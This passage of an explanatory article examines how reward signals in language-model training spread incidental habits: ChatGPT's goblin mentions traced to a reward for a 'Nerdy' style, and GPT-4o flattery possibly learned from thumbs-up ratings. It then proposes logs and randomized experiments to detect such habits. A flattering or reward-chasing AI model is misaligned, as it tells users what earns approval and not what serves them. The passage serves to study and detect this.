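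OpenAI traced ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins to a reward for a playful style called "Nerdy", which users could select. Replies in this style made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. OpenAI compared replies to the same task with and without creature words, and in 76.2% of the datasets the reward tended to be higher for replies with creature words. The reward came from OpenAI's training system, not from users' ratings, so the case can show how a habit spreads but not what a model learns from users' clicks.

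It is unclear whether the goblins themselves raised the scores. The replies that mentioned them may have scored higher because they were more playful in other ways. OpenAI could test this by replacing "goblin" with a plain word in the same reply and scoring it again.

The increase in creature words outside the Nerdy style looks more like misplaced credit. OpenAI gave the reward only in that style, yet the words increased by nearly the same proportion in replies without the style. Tang's mice similarly repeated movements that resembled the rewarded one but had almost never triggered the reward. OpenAI also suggests that later training on the models' own replies reinforced the habit. Such training teaches a model to copy every word of a chosen reply, including words unrelated to why it was chosen.

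OpenAI retired the Nerdy style in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it mentioned goblins even more than its predecessor, although it never offered the Nerdy style. This resembles a superstition that outlasts its reward, but GPT-5.5 may have copied the creature words from its training data, which contained many replies with them.

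### How to tell whether a habit earned its rewards

The companies' accounts can't show how common such accidents are, because they cover only problems that someone noticed and the company chose to publish. A harmless habit may go unnoticed. The accounts also rarely isolate a cause. OpenAI did not report results for a version of GPT-4o trained with all the other changes but without the thumbs-up signal, so readers can't tell how much of the flattery came from users' clicks.

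Better logs would help developers find out whether user ratings taught a system a habit. The logs would need to include the replies that users disliked or didn't rate as well as the ones they liked, and record every reward signal separately. Developers could then check whether the habit was more common in liked replies than in other replies to the same kind of request, and whether it began to increase before or after training on the liked replies. To detect ratings given too early, the logs would also have to link each rating to what happened later, such as the user returning a product or deleting code.

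Logs alone can't show whether users approve of a habit or of something that always accompanies it. To find out, the developer could remove the habit from a random half of the replies before users see them. If ratings fall for those replies, users were approving of the habit. If ratings stay the same, the habit was probably just present when users approved of something else. An 80% chance of detecting a drop in approval from 62% to 60% would require about 9,300 rated replies in each group. Cursor's Tab model handles more than 400 million requests a day, so a large company could collect that many quickly.

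A more direct experiment would change the replies after users have rated them. A researcher could make two copies of the training data, add "in short" to the liked replies in one and "in brief" to the liked replies in the other, and train a model on each. No user would have seen either phrase, so neither could have caused a thumbs-up. If each model then used its own phrase more often, the training would have reinforced a phrase that accompanied the reward but did not cause it. The researcher could then keep training both models on new ratings to see whether the phrases became less common once they were no longer added to liked replies.
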